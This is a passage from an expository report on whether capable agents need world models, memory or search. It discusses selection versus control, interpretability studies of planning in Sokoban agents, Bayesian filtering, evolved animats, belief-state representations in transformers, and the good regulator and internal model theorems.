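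In the rock example, a model is only a convenience, as the optionality thesis would predict. She can weigh the rocks as often as she likes, and they all remain available until she has finished. The sealing lock is different because dialling a code uses up one of three tries. Other commenters object that a spreadsheet is as much a part of the world as a rock, so the distinction between a model and the world is at most a matter of degree. Even so, thinking about a code does not use up a try.

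Demski's distinction between selection and control depends on the same features. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on its quality before trying another. Earlier tries don't affect how good later options are, and only the final choice matters. A control process follows a single path, and each decision affects both the result and the remaining options. The ordinary lock allows selection, and the sealing lock comes close to pure control. Demski notes that as the resources needed to evaluate an option go to infinity, a selection process becomes a control process, which must produce a single option and try to make it good.

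Demski also counts the bandit problem as control, because each pull wins or loses real money as well as providing information. However, Demski has no formal definition and wonders whether the two terms describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. A chess program fits both terms, because it gets one chance at each move in the real game but can internally consider many moves and take them back.

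According to Demski, the best way we know of to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, typically one that runs on a model of the environment. This supports the search thesis and counts against the optionality thesis. Wentworth adds that possibilities nobody has carried out exist only in a model. Someone comparing the weights of two rocks can put both on a balance, but an agent that can follow only one path can't try two futures and compare the results. It might still do well with a fixed rule, like the wall-follower, but if it chooses by comparing futures, it has to predict at least one of them.

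### Using models without keeping one

Even an agent that compares predicted futures may not store a model anywhere. Alex Flint describes such an agent in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Flint begins with an agent that first builds a world model and then plans with it, and assumes that both processes are some kind of gradient descent, which improves a candidate by many small adjustments. A second agent can reach the same plan by starting with any plan and repeating three steps:

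- It samples N possible world models.
- It scores each one by the objective that the first agent used for modelling, such as how well the model fits past observations.
- It adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it in each sampled model, giving more weight to models with better scores.

Let V(p, m) be the worth of plan p if model m is correct, w(m) the model's score and η the size of a small step. One round changes the plan to

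p + η × [w(m₁) ∇V(p, m₁) + … + w(m_N) ∇V(p, m_N)],

where ∇V is the direction in which changing the plan raises its worth fastest. Over many rounds, this pushes the plan towards the highest weighted average of V across all the models. The first agent maximises the same average after working out a probability for every model. Flint therefore expects both agents to arrive at the same plan, although the second never stores a best model or a probability distribution over models.

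In a simple case, a reservoir operator wants to release exactly as much water as the next storm will bring. Then V(p, m) = −(p − m)², where p is the planned release and m is the inflow in a sampled storm. Each sample moves p towards m, and p settles near the weighted average of the inflows. That average is also the operator's best forecast, but the calculation contains it only as the plan.

Flint's construction is a good objection to the idea that a capable agent must have a separate part that is its model. It supports the premise that search needs no model much less, because every adjustment to the plan relies on predictions from the sampled models. Someone with the sampler and the scores could use them to forecast the results of any action, so the agent arguably does have a world model by this report's definition, spread across a procedure. Wentworth's post also requires a subsystem that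 exchanges information with the rest of the agent only through a limited interface.

There is also a principled reason to mix the two jobs. Poole and Mackworth call a control problem separable if an agent can first find the best model and then use it to choose the best action. They write in *Acting with Reasoning* that most control problems are not separable, because which model is best usually depends on what the agent will do with it.

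The main drawback of the procedure, which Flint acknowledges, is the amount of computation it requires. If the agent samples 100 models in each of 1,000 rounds, it scores 100,000 models to make one plan, and it has to start again for the next. An agent that keeps its scores can reuse them. Flint says it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of the procedure has to separate modelling from planning, but doesn't offer a proof.

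Another of Flint's examples suggests why designers often end up with an explicit model. A computer sends out simple robots each day to collect some resource, then makes more copies of the ones that did best. This search in the world is slow, so the computer trains a predictor on the robots' video recordings and looks for policies that the predictor rates highly. It now has a clear world model and planning process, which it acquired to save time rather than to outwit another actor.

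### What Sokoban players learn

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. She can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there. The puzzle has no opponent, hidden information or element of chance, so its response to each move is purely mechanical. It is also hard, because with four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. Trying one sequence per second would take about 35,000 years, even if the player could reset the board each time.

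Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used Sokoban to study whether an agent develops a model when nobody builds one into it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they examined a neural network called a DRC agent. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the environment and trained it only to earn reward. The network is recurrent, so it carries internal state from one move to the next, and it runs three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move.

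Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result affect what it does. To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square on the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used just 32 numbers from the network's state at that square. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do.

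The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes dropped a promising route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later actions better. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because it comes mainly from looking at examples.

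A probe could in principle pick up a pattern that plays no part in the agent's decisions. To test for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent then solved the level by the long route.

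| Layer of the network | Agent's own route | Same, with random patterns | Route of a box | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effects of the random patterns varied widely, and the advantage for box routes was modest in the first layer. Still, the results as a whole are hard to explain if the decoded plans do not influence behaviour.

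Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then looked for the mechanism behind such plans in another DRC network. They found that it stores its plans in path channels, grids of numbers in which a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

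The connections between these channels extend a path by one square in the direction of the move, and negative values spread back from obstacles such as walls and prune routes leading into them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, a rule for how actions change the state. They used this understanding to alter the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards. When they strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level.

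This is some evidence against the optionality thesis. Training rewarded the network only for solving puzzles, in an environment with no other actors, and the network still developed at least part of a model and used it to search. The experiments are evidence about what training favours, but they don't show that every good Sokoban player must work this way, since a vast look-up table could play equally well. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an agent can't learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model.

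*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) tests more directly what prediction contributes. Its model, Agima, proposes a move, generates a picture of the board that would result, and uses the picture to choose its next move. The researchers trained it on puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four. When it saw the real board only once every five moves, it solved 40%. A version trained on the same tasks to choose moves without generating pictures solved 2%.

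The researchers also replaced Agima's predicted pictures with blank ones, and its success rate fell to 1%. The version that never used pictures did almost as badly. Without that comparison, the drop would be weak evidence, because a system that has learned to rely on pictures may simply be confused when they disappear. Replacing the predictions with correct pictures raised Agima's normal success rate only to 43%, so its predictions were nearly good enough for this purpose.

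The benefit of prediction depended on how many moves the agent had to make between looks at the puzzle, even though the rules stayed the same and there were never any opponents. With three moves between looks, Agima solved 53% and the version without pictures solved 10%. With ten moves, they solved 15% and 0%. With no looks after the start, Agima solved 19%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had none of this special training, solved 21%, so generating pictures evidently isn't the only way to plan ahead.

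Sokoban also provides evidence about internal state, separate from the question of models. The whole board is visible, so the best next move depends only on the present position, and an ideal player needs no memory. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, nevertheless found that networks carrying state from move to move outperformed networks without it when both did about the same amount of computation per move. The networks that carried state did best with two to four layers. At the largest computing budget, the others were still improving at 16 layers.

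Their explanation is that a network can use the state it carries between moves to continue a calculation as well as to remember the past. A two-layer network began with less complete plans than a four-layer one, but it caught up over the next few moves and performed almost as well. So an agent with limited time per move can benefit from keeping its unfinished work, even when it can see the whole board and has no opponent.

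## Hidden and changing conditions that the agent cannot influence

A Sokoban player can see everything that matters, so memory helps her only by letting her continue an unfinished calculation. When relevant conditions are hidden, past observations are evidence about the present, and an agent that discards them does worse no matter how fast it computes. This can be true even if the agent's actions don't affect the world.

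### Betting on the weather

Suppose a woman in a windowless office bets each morning on that day's weather, which is either A or B. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. A sensor on the roof reports A or B each morning and is right with probability 0.7. The bookmaker doesn't settle the bets until the end of the year, so the sensor is her only source of information, and she can't buy a better one. Her bets affect neither the weather nor what she observes, so she can choose each one without planning ahead.

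She starts with even odds and updates her belief in two steps each morning. In the prediction step, she allows for the chance that the weather has changed overnight. If she gave A a probability of p yesterday, then before looking at the sensor today she gives it

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

In the correction step, she takes account of the new report by Bayes' rule. If the sensor reports A, her new belief in A is

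p′ = 0.7q / (0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)).

If it reports B, the 0.7 and the 0.3 swap. *Acting with Reasoning* calls this combination of forward prediction and sensing "filtering". The table covers three of her mornings.

| Day | Belief in A before the report | Report | Belief in A after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.66 | A | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.76 | B | 0.57 |

On the third morning she still bets on A, while a colleague who follows the sensor bets on B. Both have the same report, and they act differently only because she remembers something from the earlier days.

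Her memory changes a bet only when q is above 0.7 or below 0.3, because otherwise the new report outweighs the prediction, so her advantage is modest. The colleague wins 70% of his bets, while she wins 73.1% on the third day, averaging over all possible reports, and about 74% in the long run. Her belief in A never rises above 0.92, however many times in a row the sensor reports A, because the weather may have changed overnight. *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics* (2015) describes the same levelling off in a very similar example, in which the hidden state changes with probability 0.2.

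Once she has calculated p, she can forget the reports. Tomorrow's weather depends only on today's weather and chance, so if she knew today's weather, the old reports would add nothing. She doesn't know it, but for any future event F,

P(F | all reports so far) = p × P(F | today is A) + (1 − p) × P(F | today is B).

The reports enter the right-hand side only through p, so two histories that lead to the same p justify the same forecasts and the same bets from then on. Statisticians call a summary like p sufficient. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this property to define a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. After 30 days there are 2^30, or about a billion, possible histories of reports, and she can replace whichever one occurred with the single number p.

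The combination lock was already evidence against the claim that agents need internal state only because of reactive actors. The weather example is further evidence, from an environment that is passive in the strictest sense.

### Whether a tally would do

She has a world model, because her belief and the two probabilities in her formulae let her forecast the weather for any future day. It is less clear that she needs one, since much cruder methods lead to nearly the same bets. For example, betting on whichever weather the sensor reported more often in the last three days wins 73.1% of the time.

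A scorekeeper does better still by keeping a running score. Each morning he multiplies yesterday's score by 2/3, then adds 1 if the sensor reports A or subtracts 1 if it reports B. He bets on A if the result is positive. After the reports A, A and B, his scores are 1, 1.67 and 0.11, so he bets on A, as she does. They bet differently after only two of the 64 possible histories of six reports, AAABAB and BBBABA. After AAABAB her belief in A is only 0.53, so his bet on B is only slightly worse than hers on A. On the sixth day her probability of winning is 74.2% and his is 74.0%.

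The scorekeeper has internal state, but his score, like the lock machine's counter, is not a world model. Turning a score of 1.67 into a forecast requires knowing how often the weather changes and how reliable the sensor is. *Agents and Environments* applies "belief state" to anything an agent remembers, so the term covers both his score and her probability.

A theorem supports the objection more generally. The weather and its sensor form a hidden Markov model, a process whose hidden state changes at random and produces observations, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) considers a predictor that looks only at the last ℓ observations and counts what followed the same string in the past. With enough data, its average error relative to a predictor that knows the true process and the entire history is at most √ε. The required ℓ grows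 only in proportion to (log n)/ε, where n is the number of hidden states, so squaring n only doubles ℓ.

The drawback is that the record the theorem requires, like a look-up table, grows exponentially with the length of the window, because the predictor has to learn separately what follows each string. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) shows how much less data an agent needs if it knows what sort of process it faces. The earlier guarantee for the window method was an error of order 1/log N after N observations. The paper's method, designed for hidden Markov models, achieves an error of order (log N)/N, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million observations, ignoring constants, the errors are about 0.07 and 0.00001. A model may therefore be worth having because it makes learning faster, even if a table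 of counts would eventually predict just as well.

### When the tally fails

A tally that gives old reports full weight soon becomes useless. If A leads by 20 in a count of all reports since January, the sensor has to report B 21 times in a row before the bet changes. The woman with the belief state switches to B after two successive reports of B, however many reports of A came before. The scorekeeper also switches after two, because his factor of 2/3 steadily reduces the weight of old reports.

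That factor suits this weather. If the weather changed on nine days out of ten, yesterday's A would be evidence for B today, and the scorekeeper would have to reverse the sign of his old score every morning. If each day's weather were independent of the last, the old reports would be useless. *Information theory, predictability and the emergence of complex life* makes this point about organisms that guess the next digit in a random sequence with no structure over time. The best strategy is always to guess the more common digit, and a more complex organism spends extra resources on machinery it can't use.

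Whoever chooses the factor therefore needs to know something about how the weather behaves. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the ideal rule for combining noisy evidence about a condition that may change. The rule is a leaky running total, much like the scorekeeper's, and how it leaks depends on how often the agent expects the condition to change. In two experiments, people learned these expectations imperfectly and used them roughly in line with the rule. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, studied tallies of the cues for and against an option, rather than of successive reports, and proved that they are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior assumptions. A tally can thus depend on assumptions about the world without representing them, and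 a defender of the optionality thesis can say that the assumptions came from the designer or natural selection, so the agent doesn't have to make them.

This reply works less well when the rate of change itself varies. If the weather is settled in some months and unsettled in others, the scorekeeper should forget slowly in the settled months and quickly in the unsettled ones, so no single forgetting factor suits both. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* argues that in such cases the speed of learning should rise and fall with the learner's uncertainty. The agent then has to estimate how quickly conditions are changing as well as what they are. A designer could add a second tally for this, but as more tallies are added and they start to adjust one another, it becomes harder to say that they aren't a model.

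A tally also fails when the order of the observations matters. In the Random–Random–XOR process, two random digits are followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and then the cycle repeats. No single digit is correlated with any other, and betting on the more common digit among the last three wins exactly half the time. Someone who knows the rule and her place in the cycle can predict every third digit with certainty, so she wins two-thirds of her bets. A large enough table of past strings could also do well, but it would have to record the order of the digits, which a tally does not.

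Behaviour often doesn't reveal which method an agent is using. *Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty* describes four experiments on how people adapt to changing visual noise. It reports that models with memory explained people's judgements better than a model without it, but the experiments could not distinguish a Bayesian learner from one that used a simple fading average. One expected difference is that the Bayesian learner adapts faster to increases in noise than to decreases. To tell whether an agent uses a world model or just a running average of past observations, researchers therefore have to look for unusual cases or look inside the agent.

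### Creatures that evolve to catch blocks

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, examined the internal workings of simulated creatures that had evolved in a simple computer game. A creature moves left or right along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. It must catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor patterns could come from a block of either size. A single observation also doesn't show which way the block is drifting, so the creature must combine observations from at least two moments to succeed.

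The block's path doesn't depend on what the creature does, although the creature's movements change its own position and what its sensors detect. The game has no actors that react to the creature.

The researchers evolved two kinds of controller with ten internal elements each. One was an artificial neural network, and the other was a "Markov brain", made in this case of simple logic gates. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 100 creatures per generation for 10,000 generations. To measure what a creature's internal states carried, they used

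R = I(E : M | S),

which is the information that the internal states M provide about the environment E beyond what the current sensor readings S already provide. A camera scores zero, because its internal state only repeats what is in front of it. In the weather example, remembering yesterday's report along with today's gives an R of about 0.06 bits.

R rose during evolution in both kinds of controller. Of the 200 Markov brains, 18 evolved to play perfectly, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. Markov brains with higher R tended to play better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that memories were harder to form in neural networks of this type. In both kinds of controller, the internal states carried more information about how the environment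 had been two steps earlier than about how it was at present, which makes sense if a creature needs two steps to detect the direction of movement.

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, varied how much memory the game required. Their creatures had two sensors and up to four internal elements. In Task 1, a creature can sometimes recognise a large block without memory, because only a large block can activate both sensors at once, but it needs memory to detect the block's direction. In Task 2, it needs memory for both. Task 3 has four block sizes but requires about as much memory as Task 2, and Task 4 requires the creature to combine information from at least three moments. The researchers ran evolution 50 times for each task, with each run lasting 60,000 generations.

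| Task | Catch blocks of size | Avoid blocks of size | Average final score | Best score with one internal element | Best score without feedback between elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 92.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 78.1% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 77.3% | 89.8% |

Comparing the first two tasks is most informative because creatures reached the same average score on both. With a single internal element, however, the best score fell from 92.2% to 75%. Task 4 is harder in several ways at once, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of memory.

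The last column shows the kind of memory. Some creatures stored information only in elements that fed their output back to themselves, which is about the simplest form of memory. Seven of the 13 runs that ended in perfect play on Task 1 produced such creatures. On Task 4, all eight runs that scored above 90% produced creatures whose elements also fed back to one another. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, say such networks have an advantage because they fit more mechanisms into the same number of elements. The limit of four elements may therefore explain part of the result, and Albantakis and colleagues don't rule out that a network without such feedback could solve Task 4.

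How much memory a creature needed also depended on its body. When the researchers disabled one sensor in Task 1, a creature could no longer recognise large blocks at a glance, so it needed more memory for the same falling blocks. Across their tests, creatures with poorer sensors or motors evolved more complex internal networks.

These experiments are good evidence that hidden conditions favour internal state even without a reactive actor. They are weaker evidence about world models, because R doesn't distinguish a model from a tally. The scorekeeper's score contains information about the weather that today's report doesn't, so it would count towards R just as the woman's belief does.

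### Networks that only predict

A network being trained to predict the next item in a sequence is much like Hutter's digit-guesser, because neither one's guesses affect what comes next. Researchers can generate the sequence from a hidden Markov model, calculate the ideal belief state after every item, and check whether the network's internal activity contains that state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for ideal beliefs about hidden states in the activity of small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One process had three hidden states, so each ideal belief was a point in a triangle, and the points formed a fractal. A linear map from the network's activity reproduced the fractal. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

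They also trained a network on the Random–Random–XOR process, which has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. A network that stored only those odds would not distinguish between beliefs that share them. Yet the distances between beliefs explained the distances between the network's representations well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while the odds for the next digit explained them poorly (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next digit.

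An agent can keep its belief state small in a complicated world by tracking independent processes separately. Five independent processes with three hidden states each have 3^5 = 243 joint states, so a full distribution over them takes 242 numbers. Tracking each process separately takes only two numbers per process, or ten in all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) found that a network trained on five such processes used about ten dimensions for nearly all the variation in its activity, although nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. Networks trained with noise that made separate tracking inaccurate still began with about ten dimensions. When the noise was strong, they gradually added more later in training. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two processes that influence each other, and a linear map recovered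 the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992.

These networks were tested on the same processes they were trained on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six ordinary language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models had to work out each process from the string. Linear maps from their activity recovered the ideal beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the part of a model's activity that encoded the belief, its predictions shifted towards those that fitted the new belief. Overwriting it with random beliefs did not have this effect.

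The tally objection applies here too. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states and found that it had learned almost exactly the best linear rule for predicting from the last eight observations. In a larger language model, they compared several candidate summaries of the past by swapping each from one sequence into another. A weighted record of the last few observations influenced predictions most. They conclude that language models use such short windows even where a longer memory would improve their predictions. They also show that a network can contain a belief without using it. In OLMo-2-1B, a linear map recovered the ideal belief well, but altering the corresponding activity didn't change the predictions as it should have.

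The two studies draw opposite conclusions from fairly similar behaviour. The main model that Balcells and colleagues tested typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. A short window can also produce something very close to the ideal belief. In the weather example, the best possible bet based on five reports wins 74.0% of the time, and using the whole history adds less than half a percentage point. So a good match with the ideal belief doesn't show that a network updates a belief step by step. For most of their processes, Balcells and colleagues did find more belief information than short windows could explain, but their overwriting experiments don't settle whether the models use the extra information for anything beyond predicting the next letter.

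*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) suggests how much a model of the hidden process may add. A network learned from text in which a hidden variable moved between eight states. A linear map recovered the ideal belief about the state from the network's activity with an R² about 0.08 higher than for a comparison network that had seen the eight states just as often. The researchers attribute the difference to the first network learning how one state constrains the next. Much of the remaining R² came from recognising which state had produced the recent text.

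A model can predict very accurately without learning the underlying laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planetary positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formulae they found were nonsensical, with a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, distances and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

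The network predicts positions extremely well, so it has a world model in the sense of internal structure that predicts its surroundings. But one can extend an ellipse without knowing what force produces it, as Kepler did before Newton. Training rewarded the network only for predicting positions, and it evidently learned regularities that were good enough for that.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on records of the board game Othello. These networks almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. The networks that relied more on the true board state also adapted better to new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

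## What control theory proves about regulators and models

Experiments can show that evolution or training produced a model in a particular case, but not that every successful agent must have one. Control theory, the study of devices that keep a quantity where it should be, has theorems that seem to prove this more general claim. The best known is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby wrote that the theorem changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory", which contradicts the optionality thesis, and they concluded that the brain must model its environment.

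### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns three variables. S is the state of the system that the regulator has to deal with, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which depends on the other two through a fixed function ψ:

Z = ψ(R, S).

In Conant and Ashby's example, a hunter fires at a pheasant flying past. S represents the bird and the gun, R represents events in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is good if the shot hits the bird. Disturbances such as the wind and the angle of flight make S vary, with fixed probabilities p(S). A regulator's behaviour is described by p(R | S), the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

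One could call a regulator good if the outcome always falls within some desired set, or if the typical error is small. Conant and Ashby mention both criteria but use a third, the entropy of the outcome:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if no other choice of p(R | S) gives a lower entropy.

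Suppose that days are equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. Heating on cold days, cooling on hot days and doing nothing on mild days would each bring a room to 20 degrees. One regulator gets the cold and hot days right, but on mild days it tosses a coin between doing nothing and heating, which brings the room to 25 degrees. The room is then at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 25 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. (*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* works through an abstract case with the same probabilities.)

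The regulator can lower the entropy by making the likelier outcome likelier still. If two outcomes have probabilities p ≥ q, and it shifts an amount δ from the second to the first, the entropy changes at the rate

dH/dδ = log₂[(q − δ) / (p + δ)],

which is negative because q − δ is smaller than p + δ. So it should stop tossing the coin and always do nothing on mild days, which brings the entropy to zero. The same argument works whenever a random choice in one state leads to different outcomes. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state.

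It might still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Without this last bit of randomness, each state leads to exactly one action:

R = h(S).

In their theorem, Conant and Ashby prove only that the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. They call the regulator a model because this function, h, maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

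The regulator's actions don't affect S, so the probabilities p(S) are the same under every policy. The actions affect only the outcome, through ψ, just as heating changes the room but not the weather outside. Conant and Ashby call S the regulator's "opponent", even though it doesn't respond to the regulator. They allow p(S) to drift slowly, and the best mapping then drifts with it, but the regulator doesn't cause the drift. The theorem is thus about a passive setting. If it really proved that regulators need models, it would refute the optionality thesis.

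The Good Regulator Theorem doesn't prove that a regulator needs an internal model, because h, the mapping from system states to regulator actions, is only a policy, like the commuter's rule "if wet, take umbrella". A look-up table with one row per state would also satisfy the theorem. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that even a device that passes on its input would count as a model. *A straightforward explanation* adds that h might prescribe the same action in every state, so that the regulator's action reveals nothing about the system. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F keeps the entropy of the room's temperature close to zero.

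The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. It therefore does not cover hidden conditions, which were the weather bettor's reason for keeping a belief.

### Adding memory and a later choice of goals

Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator data X that may only partly reveal S, and having it maximise expected payoff instead of minimising entropy. If two values of X lead to the same probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator acts the same way after both. Its action therefore depends only on P(S | X), the belief that Bayes' rule would give it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also lets chance affect the outcome. But the regulator might still be a lookup table that never calculates this belief.

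Wentworth's main addition is that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first receives X and keeps only a summary, M. It then receives Y, which determines the best action in each state, and must act using only M and Y.

Suppose the woman who bets on the weather has to summarise the sensor's reports in a note and then forget them. If she will always face an even bet on A or B, the note needs only one letter. Suppose instead that, after she has written it, the bookmaker draws a price c at random for a ticket that pays 1 unit if today's weather is A. She should buy the ticket if her belief in A is higher than c. If one series of reports leads to a belief of 0.57 and another to 0.70, then at a price of 0.60 she should buy after the second but not after the first, so her note has to distinguish them. The same is true of any two different beliefs, as long as the price can fall between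 them. Two series that lead to the same belief call for the same decision at every price, so the shortest adequate note will treat them alike. In symbols,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′).

The note must therefore record her belief and nothing else, though possibly in code. The result doesn't require the bookmaker to react to her, since he draws his prices at random regardless of what she does.

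Wentworth lists four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions, the information must arrive in stages, storage must be limited enough that the regulator keeps as little as possible, and the regulator must face enough different problems depending on the later information. If storage were unlimited, the woman could copy out every report. If the price could only be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, she could store a single digit, because she would only need to know which prices her belief exceeded. How much she has to remember about the weather therefore depends on how varied her later decisions are.

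This comes much closer to proving that an agent needs a model, but the theorem determines only what the memory has to contain, not how the agent uses it. The lock machine's counter also corresponds exactly to a belief, but it is not a world model. The woman differs from the machine because she can use her note to answer questions she hasn't yet faced. To do that, she needs both the note and a rule for turning a belief and a price into a decision. However, a large enough table, with a row for every combination of note and price, would work in place of the rule.

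### Cancelling a sine wave

A second result, the internal model principle, is more specific about what the controller must contain. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) write in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* that engineers now regard it as a template for many theorems more than as a single theorem. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2014) describes an internal model as a part of the controller that can reproduce the behaviour of the outside signal.

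An industrial example from Gan, Qiu and Wang, in *An Adaptive Sinusoidal Disturbance Rejection Controller for Single-Input-Single-Output Systems*, is a milling machine whose speed ripples. In a simplified version, let x be the difference between the machine's speed and its target, d the disturbance and u the controller's correction. A dot stands for a rate of change:

ẋ = −x + u + d.

Left alone, an error in the speed would fade away, but the disturbance keeps pushing. Suppose it is a steady sine wave, like the height of the tip of a clock hand that turns at constant speed. The lecture chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* generates such a wave with two variables:

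ẇ₁ = ωw₂, ẇ₂ = −ωw₁, with d = w₁.

Here ω is the speed at which the hand turns. The hand's length and starting angle set the size and timing of the wave, and both can take any value. Neither x nor u appears in these equations, so the disturbance is passive in the strict sense, although the machine's speed responds mechanically to the controller. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares the outside world to an orchestra and the controlled machine to an audience that listens closely but can't affect the music.

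The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so that u = −kx. If ω and the height of the wave are both 1, the speed then swings above and below its target by

1 / √((1 + k)² + 1).

The error is 0.71 without any control, 0.10 when k is 9 and 0.01 when k is 99. A stronger push shrinks the error but never removes it.

Now suppose a controller does remove it, so that x stays at zero. Then ẋ is zero as well, and the first equation gives

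u = −d.

The controller has to keep producing a perfect sine wave. But its only input is x, which is now always zero, so it has to generate the wave by itself. Since the size and timing of the disturbance can vary, it also has to be able to generate every wave of that frequency. In effect, it needs a clock hand of its own:

ṁ₁ = ωm₂ + x, ṁ₂ = −ωm₁, with u = −m₁.

These equations are the same as the disturbance's when x is zero. A nonzero x adjusts the length and angle of the controller's hand until they match the disturbance's. The error then goes to zero whatever the size and timing of the wave, and would still do so if the machine's own errors faded at a different rate.

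This controller has a world model even in the narrow sense, because running its two equations forward predicts the disturbance at any later time. The model covers only the disturbance, and the controller uses it without comparing alternatives. The controller is therefore a clear case of an agent that has to predict something but doesn't have to search, in surroundings where no other actor reacts to it.

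### What the principle assumes

Wonham proves the principle for a general class of systems under four conditions:

- The whole system settles down, so that the effects of its starting state disappear.
- The error reaches exactly zero.
- Only errors drive the controller from outside, so it runs by itself while there are none.
- Different states of the outside world eventually make a difference to the controller.

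He can also derive the third condition instead of assuming it, if regulation must stay perfect under a wide enough range of changes to the machine and its surroundings.

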